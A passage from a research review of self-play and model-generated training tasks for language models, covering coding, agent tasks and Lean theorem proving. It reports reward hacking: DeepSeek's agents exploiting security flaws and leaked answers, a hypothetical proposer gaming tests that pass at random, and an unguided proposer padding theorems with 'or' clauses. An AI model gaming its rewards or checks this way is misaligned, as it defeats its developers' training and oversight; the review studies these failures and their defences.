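| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The problem was visible earlier in accuracy on the training tasks. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44. With 40% admitted, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average over a broader mixture of tasks was still slightly above its starting level.

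A gate that admits every valid task and 40% of invalid ones has a Youden's J of 0.6. On fixed tasks, verifiers with a J that high did little damage. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a much higher J, because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose because the earlier J measured errors in marking answers, while this one measures errors in admitting tasks. The solver here was also rewarded for agreement rather than truth. Invalid tasks can make up more than 40% of the training pool. If three-quarters of a proposer's tasks are invalid, about 55% of the tasks this gate admits will be invalid.

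Another run filtered strictly for 150 steps, then began admitting 5% of invalid tasks. At step 500, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, admitting 5% of invalid tasks did much more harm when it started late than when it started at the beginning. Chance differences between runs may explain some of this.

#### Is a strict gate enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stable training, whatever the reward. Their runs support this, but other experiments suggest a limit. Shafayat and colleagues used competition problems that all had definite answers, yet training on majority votes still collapsed on the hardest set. A gate guarantees that a right answer exists, but the solver's answers may not agree on it. The runs by Pu and colleagues may have been too short to collapse, at no more than 700 steps, or the model's most common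 answer may have been right more often on their task.

### The stable run stalled

The second finding of *Survive or Collapse* matters just as much for the question of harder training data. Even with a strict gate and true outputs, learning went through three phases:

1. For the first 160 steps, the proposer supplied new problems and accuracy rose quickly.
2. From step 160 to about step 440, few new problems arrived. The solver kept practising on the stored ones and improved more slowly.
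3. After that, the stored problems had nothing more to teach, and accuracy stopped rising.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals were still entering the pool in the strictest run of the leak experiment, or about one new task from the 128 proposals at each step. With a looser gate, that share stayed flat until the leak was large enough to cause a collapse.

Most late proposals failed because they were the wrong difficulty for the solver. The reward may have made this worse. Pu and colleagues give the proposer the highest reward when the solver always fails, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a task. Pu and colleagues' model was also small, so a stronger proposer might go longer before stalling. But Absolute Zero's evidence that larger models kept improving concerns training beyond 200 steps, and the first phase in Pu and colleagues' experiment lasted 160, so that evidence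 is of little help in judging whether a stall might come later.

Pu and colleagues suggest changing how the system controls difficulty, or occasionally adding outside tasks. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a version of the first idea in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. Their proposer invents planning problems, such as choosing how much of each product to make at the lowest cost, and writes each one both in words and as equations. A commercial optimisation program then finds the true best value, and the proposer gets no reward if the program can't find one.

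For valid problems, the reward depends on structure, such as how many of the constraints share variables. After each round, the system finds the problems of medium difficulty for the current solver and uses their structure to set the target. This worked better than rewarding the solve rate directly, because the structural score gives the proposer specific features to aim for and a solve rate does not. The resulting model matched others that had trained on tens of thousands of annotated problems. One weakness is that the optimisation program checks the equations but not whether the description in words matches them.

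### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei and colleagues, at Meta, looked for new problems in real software. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model access to repositories, which are the stored files of software projects, with everything needed to run them. The model received no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. It worked as follows:

1. As proposer, the model explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests, and breaks the code so that some tests fail. It then removes or weakens tests to hide the bug.
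2. The computer checks the bug. The chosen tests have to pass on the original code, and enough of them have to fail on the broken code. Undoing the change to any one file has to repair at least one failing test, which shows that every change is part of the bug.
3. As solver, the same model receives the broken code and the missing tests, which tell it what the code should do.
4. The computer restores the original test files and runs them on the repaired code.

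When a repair fails, the resulting code becomes a new bug for the solver to fix. These second-order bugs look more like real programming mistakes than bugs made by deleting code do.

The proposer earns −1 if the bug fails the checks and −0.8 if the solver always or never repairs it. Otherwise

reward = 1 − 1.8 × solve rate

A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775. The solver might fail all eight attempts on a harder bug, which would then earn −0.8, so the best target is a true solve rate of about 20%.

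Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It scored higher throughout than a model trained on the same repositories with human issue descriptions and tests. Scores kept improving during the run, but 150 steps is short, and the stable run in *Survive or Collapse* was still in its fast phase at that point.

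The repositories supply most of the human knowledge that Absolute Zero lacked. People wrote the code, its history and most of its tests, so both the problems and the check contain that knowledge. The way bugs were made also mattered. When simply told to add a bug, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and combining those bugs with ones made by reversing old changes from the project's history worked best.

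As in Absolute Zero, rewarding the proposer for difficulty made almost no difference. A proposer rewarded only for passing the checks did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues think a solve rate estimated from eight attempts is too noisy to be much use as a training signal. However, a model that kept inventing bugs improved more than one trained only to repair bugs from earlier runs.

#### How a clever proposer could stop the learning

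The rules of Go prevent either player from making the game pointless, but Wei and colleagues argue that a proposer has no such restriction. They describe strategies that would earn the proposer the maximum reward while teaching the solver nothing.

The simplest trick is a test that fails at random 80% of the time, which keeps the solve rate at 20% however good the solver becomes. Running every test twice would expose this, but the proposer could instead make the result depend on the exact text of the solver's code. The test would then give the same result every time for the same code, but pass or fail different repairs effectively at random. It would pass the kind of gate that kept the runs in *Survive or Collapse* stable.

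Without cheating, a proposer could also set long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improves. Every task would be valid and suitably difficult, but the solver would practise only one skill. Joining several moderately hard tasks has the same effect.

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their model found them. They recommend basing tasks on varied real data and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They also advise against running this kind of self-play to its limit, although that is the usual approach in Go.

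#### A repeat with smaller gains

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built their own version of Meta's method and got much less from it. Starting from 101 software issues, they raised the SWE-Bench Pro score of a released 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model from 27.7% to only 29.1% over three rounds, a gain about as large as the variation between test runs. Meta started from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, which may have left it more room to improve, and used 512 GPUs for each run.

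A separate diagnosis showed one reason why progress was slow. The solver tried to repair each of 63 invented bugs four times. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, so 79% of the bugs provided no training signal. But four failures don't show that a bug is beyond the solver, because it would fail all four attempts 41% of the time on a bug with a true solve rate of 20%.

A stronger Qwen model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. Liang and colleagues first trained the solver on that model's repairs, then used reinforcement learning on bugs that the solver could now sometimes fix. This raised the score to 31.7%, and it was still rising in the last round. A repair still had to pass the tests to count as correct, but the solver was now learning partly from the stronger model.

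### Writing the solution first

A proposer could avoid impossible tasks by building each one around a solution. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Liu, Mei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) used this approach to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They looked for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check.

One example task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The traveller must not repeat a city, hotel or restaurant, and the limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan requires searching many combinations, but checking a proposed plan takes only a few comparisons.

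To make such a task, an agent collects data from the internet and writes tools for looking things up in it. It then proposes a simple task, with one program that solves it and another that checks the answer. The solving program can use only the tools, as any solver must. If the solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the programs. It then makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs each time.

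The developers kept only tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, each with its own data and tools. In a sample of 50 tasks, the model that had written them solved 12% at the first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62% at the first attempt and 82% within four, so most of the tasks were difficult but solvable.

Because a model wrote the checks, they are less independent than a Python interpreter. Requiring a solution to pass catches impossibly strict checks, a common error in the model-written tests that Chen and colleagues studied. Neither this requirement nor keeping only tasks with at least one success catches checks that are too lenient. If the agent misunderstands its own task, it can also write a solution and a check that share the mistake.

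Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone still substantially improved an early version of the model on three tool-use benchmarks, with tools it had not seen in training. Training only on coding and search tasks did not improve those scores. The experiment used one batch of tasks, so it doesn't show whether a sequence of harder batches would keep helping.

#### Fifteen rounds of harder tasks

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent produced such a sequence in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*. Their tasks require an agent to type commands to a computer through a terminal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds steps to an existing task's solution, then updates the check and the instructions to match. The new task is accepted only if the solution passes the check on a fresh system. Further checks reject tasks with shortcuts or hidden requirements. Accepted tasks become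 the starting points for the next round.

Fifteen rounds of generation, starting from 639 tasks, produced 37,484 more at about five cents each. The typical solution grew from 67 lines to 374. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the first round's tasks within four attempts, but only 2.5% of the last round's. The share of new tasks that passed the checks and the mix of subjects both stayed steady, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit.

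This result is very different from the one in *Survive or Collapse*, where the proposer ran out of suitable problems. A model can extend a working solution into a task that it would almost never solve from the instructions alone. But the two results measure different things, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not train between rounds and its tasks only had to be valid, not matched to a solver's ability. By the last round, most of the tasks would have been too hard for the model to learn from.

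The tasks did improve another model. Reinforcement learning on them raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 by 4 to 9 percentage points on three terminal benchmarks.

Some of the extra difficulty may come from the tasks getting longer. By the strictest scoring, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell from 72% on the original tasks to 4% in round 15. If each round added one independent step that the model got right 82% of the time, its success rate would fall by about that much even if no step were harder than the last. Such a task would be like the chain of moderately hard tasks that Wei and colleagues warned about. Long tasks are still useful practice for an agent, but they may not teach it to solve problems that need a new idea.

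Length can also be a poor guide to how much sustained work a task needs. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measured the depth of terminal tasks in turns, or exchanges between the agent and the computer. The existing synthetic datasets it examined had typical depths of 5 to 9 turns. The paper's method produced tasks with a typical depth of 45 turns, at about $1.08 each. Merging each task's separate stages into one instruction did not reduce depth for 68% of the 25 tasks tested, so most of the depth did not come from joining stages together.

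### Training a model to build tasks

By September 2026, DeepSeek was training a model specifically to construct tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rewards for difficulty and correctness. A task counts as correct if there is no serious mismatch between the problem, the environment and the check. The company calls the model's ability to build its own tasks "far from perfect".

The coding tasks start from public repositories or from work sessions of employees and partners, especially sessions in which the model did badly. One agent chooses a starting point and decides what the tests should check. Another sets up the software, writes the tests and removes traces of the solution. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts to find errors in the task and ways to cheat. A repair agent corrects these problems, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard,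 and sends the task back for another inspection. When developers reuse a task in a later training run, the new attempts provide more evidence about its quality.

Running the tests still decides whether an answer passes, but models write the tests and judge whether they are fair. Real sessions and repositories keep supplying new material, as Wei and colleagues recommended.

Scores on coding benchmarks kept rising as reinforcement learning continued. To raise them further, DeepSeek merged models from separate runs and started new runs from the result. It attributes essentially all of the gains from this stage to better data and environments, since the training methods were standard. These results are the strongest evidence here of continued improvement at a leading developer's scale, but they don't separate the effect of better tasks from that of more training, or show how much of the benefit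 came from training the task builder.

The agents also often attempted reward hacking, in some cases by exploiting recently disclosed security flaws or finding answers that had leaked through a software package server. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each agent could do and which parts of the network it could reach. An agent that can change files or reach the network may be able to interfere with the test, so as agents become more capable, developers have to protect the machine that runs the check as well as improve the tasks.

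## Invented theorems checked by a proof assistant

A software test tries a program on a limited number of inputs, so a faulty program can pass. Mathematics allows a stricter check with a proof assistant, a program that confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms or from earlier results. It catches subtle errors that DeepSeek's trained grader can miss. Most of the systems below use a proof assistant called Lean.

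A loop that invents theorems therefore has a nearly perfect verifier. It still needs a source of theorems that are worth proving.

### Self-play in board games

The main precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no human games to learn from.

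AlphaZero's neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search then explores what could follow the promising moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves chosen after searching, and its predictions closer to the actual results. The updated network then plays the next games.

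In AlphaZero, the gap is between the network's first guess at a move and its choice after a search. Training narrows this gap, and searching with the improved network widens it again. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

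Like Go, chess and shogi combine an exact check with an opponent that improves along with the learner.

### A prover has no opponent

Theorem proving can use Lean in place of the rules of a game, but it has nothing to serve as the opponent, because a theorem doesn't get harder as the prover improves. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) also point out that every game of chess starts from the same position, and play leads from there to all the others, while no single statement leads to the rest of mathematics. Someone therefore has to supply the statements a prover starts from.

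Letting two provers compete on a fixed set of theorems doesn't help for long. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a set of 100 theorems from an archive of existing proofs, plus Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The prover that proves more of the set wins. Competition would improve the provers until they could prove all 100 theorems. Only Goldbach's conjecture would then be left, and it is so much harder that small improvements would make no difference, so the matches would no longer show which prover was better.

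People can help by choosing the statements. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) found that a prover could solve progressively harder statements from a set of varied difficulty, and suggested that such sets can make up for the lack of self-play. Writing a formal statement takes much less work than writing its proof. But even a large set eventually runs out of problems at the right level.

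### AlphaProof

Hubert and colleagues modelled Google DeepMind's AlphaProof on AlphaZero. AlphaProof first learned from general code and mathematics and from human-written Lean proofs. It then trained by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, using a search like AlphaZero's. A version of the company's Gemini model had produced these statements by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, many times each.

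The translations often changed the meaning of a problem. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. These mistakes did less harm than invalid tasks in the coding experiments, which could ruin training because the solver earned rewards on tasks with no right answer. A mistranslated theorem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, so a bad statement mostly wastes computation.

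A scheduling program chooses what AlphaProof attempts next. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves on only some attempts, and it allows more search time after a failure. It less often chooses statements that AlphaProof always proves or has failed on many times. Choosing from a large pool like this keeps the difficulty roughly matched to AlphaProof's ability, as playing an equal opponent does in Go.

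By the end of training, AlphaProof had settled all but a fraction of the pool. Training took about 80,000 TPU days (one TPU day is one of Google's machine-learning chips running for a day), and producing the statements took about 100,000.

#### Variants of a single problem

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by searching, Gemini writes variants of the problem as new training data, guided by examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. A variant might simplify or generalise the problem, state a lemma (a smaller result that could serve as a step in the proof), or explore an analogy. Promising variants become starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem together.

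The table shows the share of problems solved on two sets that AlphaProof had not trained on: 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and 189 problems from the Putnam undergraduate contest.

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

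Training on variants added 15 to 17 points to the scores from the longest search, but it used 1,000 times as much computation. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, each tenfold increase in time had added 4 to 5 points. Between 12 hours of search and 500 days of training on variants, each tenfold increase added 5 to 6. If longer searches had kept adding points at the earlier rate, they would have come within about three points of the same scores. Their gains would probably have slowed, since searches solve the easiest problems first, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the variants from that of the extra computation.

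At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems after experts had translated them into Lean. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. The two problems AlphaProof didn't solve were both in combinatorics. On past IMO problems, it also did worse in combinatorics, where it solved 20%, than in algebra (73%) or number theory (76%). A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold.

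### Conjectures from solved problems

The Gemini model that wrote AlphaProof's variants did not learn from the results. In other systems, the proposer also trains.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an agent that started from axioms alone and practised only on conjectures it had invented. It got steadily better at proving theorems that people had written, including 35 from a logic textbook. Only its final version could prove that (n + 1) + m equals (n + m) + 1 for all whole numbers, which requires a proof by induction. So practice on invented theorems can help an agent prove theorems people care about, though the ones tested here were elementary.

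Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, applied the idea to a language model that had already learned to write proofs. Rejection sampling on a fixed set of theorems is soon limited by a shortage of correct proofs, and they wanted to avoid this. In one experiment, when their model could prove about 11% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, they had it write 2.5 million attempted proofs of the rest. Only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

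STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover, fills the space between solved and unsolved statements with conjectures. One model acts as both proposer and solver:

1. The proposer receives a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma used in it. It writes a new, related statement.
2. The solver makes several attempts at the new statements and at the unproved statements in the collection, dividing its effort equally between them.
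3. Lean checks the proofs, and the solver trains on the correct ones.
4. The proposer trains on the conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof also has to use the lemma, and the conjecture has to pass filters that remove inelegant statements.

The solver proved at least 47% of the conjectures. This figure counts statements, while the 131 counts individual proofs, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. The conjectures still gave the model far more correct proofs to train on.

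After writing 241 million proofs and 3.6 million conjectures, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best result, from repeated rejection sampling without conjectures, was 13.2%. That result came from a different system, so the conjectures may not account for the whole difference. Dong and Ma got better evidence of the conjectures' effect from a second experiment, which used another proof assistant, Isabelle. They took several versions of the model from one training run and continued training each with and without conjectures. The runs with conjectures improved faster whether the starting version was weak or strong.

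### When the supply of theorems can keep growing

*STP* needed its elegance filters to remove needlessly complicated conjectures. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) explain why a proposer may drift towards such conjectures even when the loop seems to be working.

They picture theorems as points in a network. A link joins two theorems if every prover of the kind in question has nearly the same chance of proving either one. The proposer moves at random along links from theorems in the current training set, and the prover trains on what it finds. Chen and Li proved that the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially if the network is well connected. For every finite set of theorems, this requires

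links leading out of the set ≥ (1/κ) × total number of links at each theorem in the set, added up

where κ is a fixed number. Imagine that the theorems formed a single long chain. A stretch of 100 neighbouring theorems would have only two links leading out, one at each end, and a stretch of a million would also have two. No fixed κ would work, and the prover would advance a little at a time. In a tree where every theorem leads to several new ones, a large part of any set lies at its edge, so the number of known theorems can keep multiplying.

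The result depends on strong assumptions about how provers generalise and how theorems relate to one another. It also does not establish whether the new theorems are interesting, since a prover could learn exponentially many theorems that are all longer and longer pieces of arithmetic.

Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of those the prover already has. Suppose two provers each have six theorems. If the first prover's theorems are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has more new theorems within reach. Chen and Li's improved proposer chooses a mixture of neighbouring theorems that lead in different directions.

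This problem doesn't arise in the same way in chess because, as Chen and Li note, chess players compete, whereas a proposer and a prover cooperate. A player who makes pointlessly complicated moves loses games, but a proposer that writes pointlessly complicated theorems can still earn its full reward.

### Self-guided self-play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in a long self-play run and how to stop the proposer from drifting. They examined how many of a fixed set of difficult theorems a model could eventually prove by inventing easier ones along the way.

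Their method adds a guide, a third copy of the model that judges the invented problems. Each round works as follows:

1. For every target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes one related theorem that should be easier and should help with proving the target.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores the invented theorems.
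4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
5. The proposer trains by reinforcement learning on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

The reward is

reward = (1 − solve rate) × guide's score

The first factor becomes 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of that round. The guide's score is

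guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5. Complexity rates how complicated the theorem's conclusion is, from 0 to 4, and any theorem rated 3 or 4 gets a guide score of 0. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes assumptions it doesn't need and 0 otherwise. The best possible score is 8. The examples in the table are hypothetical, and their rewards are shown before the method rescales them within each round.

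| Invented theorem | Attempts that succeed | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and clear | 2 of 8 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Useful, but with a cluttered conclusion and a needless assumption | 2 of 8 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 3.00 |
| Clear, but unrelated to the target | 2 of 8 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.00 |
| Useful, but with a very tangled conclusion | 2 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful and clear, but too hard | 0 of 8 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 0 |

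The method assumes that a model can recognise a useful stepping stone to a theorem it can't prove. This is another kind of gap, between judging which problems would help and proving the theorem itself.

All three roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained heavily on Lean. The guide did not change during the run, but its guidance came partly from outside the model. After a long trial run, the researchers revised the guide's instructions to penalise flaws they had seen in the invented theorems. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in the right format only 55% of the time.

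#### The target theorems

The targets came from a large collection of problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, that a program had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues used two other provers to remove easy theorems, and also removed statements that a prover could disprove. They then drew 5,000 at random from the rest and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible, which left 3,323. Some false statements may have survived these checks, so even a perfect prover might not reach 100%.

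#### Results

The main measure is the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once during the run. To estimate where this share would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

share proved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the number of answers the model has generated, R₀ is the starting share, C_mid is the midpoint of the curve, and B controls how steeply it rises. A is the ceiling the share would approach with unlimited computation.

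The fitted ceiling was 67.1% for the full method, about 7% higher than for the best version of reinforcement learning without invented theorems. The ceilings are extrapolations, but during the run itself, self-guided self-play took fewer than 80 rounds to prove more targets than the estimated ceiling for reinforcement learning alone. It also overtook STP after about a million generated answers.

Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 targets unproved when it ended after 4 million answers. The full method proved almost 10% of these after 8 million. This comparison favors the full method, because it covers only theorems the other run failed to prove and allows twice as many answers. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have proved a few of them too.

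After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did in four attempts at each. The small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. A long run can therefore make up for a large difference in size on a fixed set of problems, but this does not show that the small model had become the better prover in general.

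If the invented theorems are useful stepping stones, the solver should learn from more of them as it gets close to proving a target. Bailey and colleagues found this pattern in the last 300 targets the solver proved. The theorem invented for a target was more often suitable for training in the rounds just before the solver proved that target than in earlier rounds. But a solver that was improving for any reason would also be able to prove more of the invented theorems over time, so the experiments that removed parts of the method are better evidence.

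### Removing parts of the method

The table lists the versions that Bailey and colleagues compared. The solver trained in the same way in all of them.

| Version | Proposer sees targets | Guide | Proposer trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both of the above, better than no invented theorems |
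| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than no invented theorems |

#### Without the guide

Without the guide, the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate. After about 4 million answers, it began to produce many more theorems that were suitable for training, but these did not help the solver prove more targets. The share of theorems with conclusions made of several clauses joined by "or" rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets.

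For example, the statement "for every whole number n, either n² + n is even, or n is prime, or n is greater than 50" is true because the first clause is always true, and the other two add nothing. But a solver has to work out which clause to prove, and it will sometimes choose the wrong one. Adding clauses can therefore lower the solve rate to the level that earns the most reward, without requiring any new mathematics.

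This is reward hacking by the proposer. Wei and colleagues had warned that a proposer in coding self-play could meet its difficulty target by joining several tasks together, and the proposer here did something similar.

With the guide, the invented theorems stayed about as long as the targets and had about as few "or" clauses. In one case, the guided and unguided proposers each invented a theorem to help with a problem about the sides of a triangle. The guided proposer added an assumption about which side was longest, a natural way to divide the proof into cases, while the unguided one wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives.

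The effect on the number of targets proved is less certain. The two ceilings differ by 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling typically varied by 1.1 points, and they advise caution about smaller differences. But if each ceiling has an independent error of 1.1 points, the error in the difference is also about 1.6 points. Leaving out the last 30% of the data changed the full method's ceiling by a similar amount.

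The full method was ahead throughout the run, which suggests that the benefit is real but small. A longer run might show a larger benefit, since the unguided proposer produced its worst theorems only late in training.

#### Without the targets

In another version, the proposer didn't see the targets and received a fixed instruction to write an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more targets than it did without invented theorems.

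This version also lacked the guide, so comparing it with the full method mixes two changes. The better comparison is with the version that had targets but no guide, which did much better than reinforcement learning alone even though many of its theorems were needlessly complicated. Showing the proposer what the solver was failing to prove therefore seems to have mattered much more than judging the quality of the proposer's theorems.

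#### With a frozen proposer

One way to prevent the proposer from learning bad habits is not to train it. Bailey and colleagues tried this, and the solver still did better than it did without invented theorems. But as the solver improved, fewer of the invented theorems were hard enough to learn from, and the method eventually became little different from training on the targets alone.

AlphaProof also uses a proposer that doesn't learn. It may have avoided the same problem by starting with hundreds of thousands of variants for each target, whereas this experiment produced one for each unproved target in every round. AlphaProof also stops once it has proved the target, so it needs useful variants only until then.

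#### When the solver loses variety

The proposer also depends on the solver's proofs varying between attempts. If the solver writes nearly the same proof every time, it will solve a theorem in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it cannot learn which theorems are better.

Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the solver with CISPO, a common kind of reinforcement learning that compares the answers within each group. The solver quickly lost variety, and solve rates clustered at 0% and 100%. Adding the proposer and guide gave essentially the same fitted ceiling as CISPO alone.

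The main method trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it usually failed to prove, and the solver's attempts stayed varied. Bailey and colleagues think new theorems kept the solver from settling into one way of writing proofs, while its varied attempts gave the proposer a useful range of solve rates. They expect CISPO could also work with an added term that rewards variety.

### Which theorems are worth proving

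Lean checked proofs equally strictly in all of these runs, but an exact check on answers doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving. The run that gained nothing from its invented theorems had many that were true, suitably difficult and correctly proved, but learning to prove them didn't help with the targets. The coding run in *Survive or Collapse* stalled for a different reason, a lack of valid problems.

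In self-guided self-play, it is mainly people who decide what is worth solving. They wrote most of the original problems behind the targets, and the researchers chose which flaws the guide should penalise. The guide is a language model that grades each theorem against this rubric, so a proposer could in principle learn to exploit it, as other models have exploited rubric graders. Bailey and colleagues saw no sign of this within 200 rounds.

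They expect a fixed guide to become inadequate on the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on what happened during the run, scoring theorems highly if the solver learned from them shortly before it proved the target. Lean could then provide evidence of whether a problem was useful, as well as whether an answer was correct. But this evidence would arrive late, and there would be none for targets the solver never proved.

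Even a guide of this kind would need someone to choose the targets. Hubert and colleagues describe judging which mathematics is interesting or beautiful as an open research question. They also note that contest problems rely on a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematicians keep adding new ones.

In late 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of much harder theorems than those in any of these experiments. In December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one particular space is a counterexample. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that OpenAI gave two proofs, but only one had a Lean version by December 5. According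 to Aaronson, the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP also came with Lean versions. These results show how far AI can get on problems where a program can check the proof, but not which training data made this possible or whether it included invented theorems.

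## Invented pretraining data with no human examples

Nearly all the language models in the earlier sections were trained on human text before they invented any problems. If a model could invent its pretraining data too, only computation would limit the supply of examples. A well-known objection to this idea comes from information theory.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and publishes 60 of the results. However cleverly you process those 60 results, you will learn nothing about the other 40. The data processing inequality is the general form of this statement. Let X be an unknown feature of the world, D a dataset about it, and Z a model trained on D. The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X, and

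I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

The inequality assumes that X affects the model only through D. Training can involve random choices, as long as they are unrelated to X.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, applied this to repeated self-training. If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, it can't contain more information about X than the previous model did. If an external signal S also influences training, such as the result of running a program, the limit for the model after round t + 1 becomes

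I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information about X that the signal adds to what the model already contains. The loop can gain information only while this term is above zero.

Li and colleagues conclude that closed loops will usually degrade. For example, they repeatedly retrained a model on its own judgements of whether answers met a user's requirements. The model rejected more answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers never changed.

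The inequality allows the information to stay constant, so a decline like this one also requires errors in sampling or training. The inequality limits information rather than accuracy, and the models that graded their own puzzle answers became more accurate by making better use of the information they already contained.

### What a learner with limited computation can gain

The inequality also doesn't account for the work of deriving consequences from known facts. A person who knows how to multiply still has to work out 7,919 × 6,841, and AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by practising from the rules alone. By the standard definitions, neither the calculation nor the practice provides any information to someone who knows the rules, because the rules already determine every product and the best move in every position.

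Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information for learners with limited computation. Consider every program that can predict a dataset within a fixed amount of computing time, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data with its help

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner with that much time can find. The second term represents whatever still looks random. The researchers can estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This area is small for very simple data, because the loss drops almost at once, and almost zero for noise, because the loss never drops.

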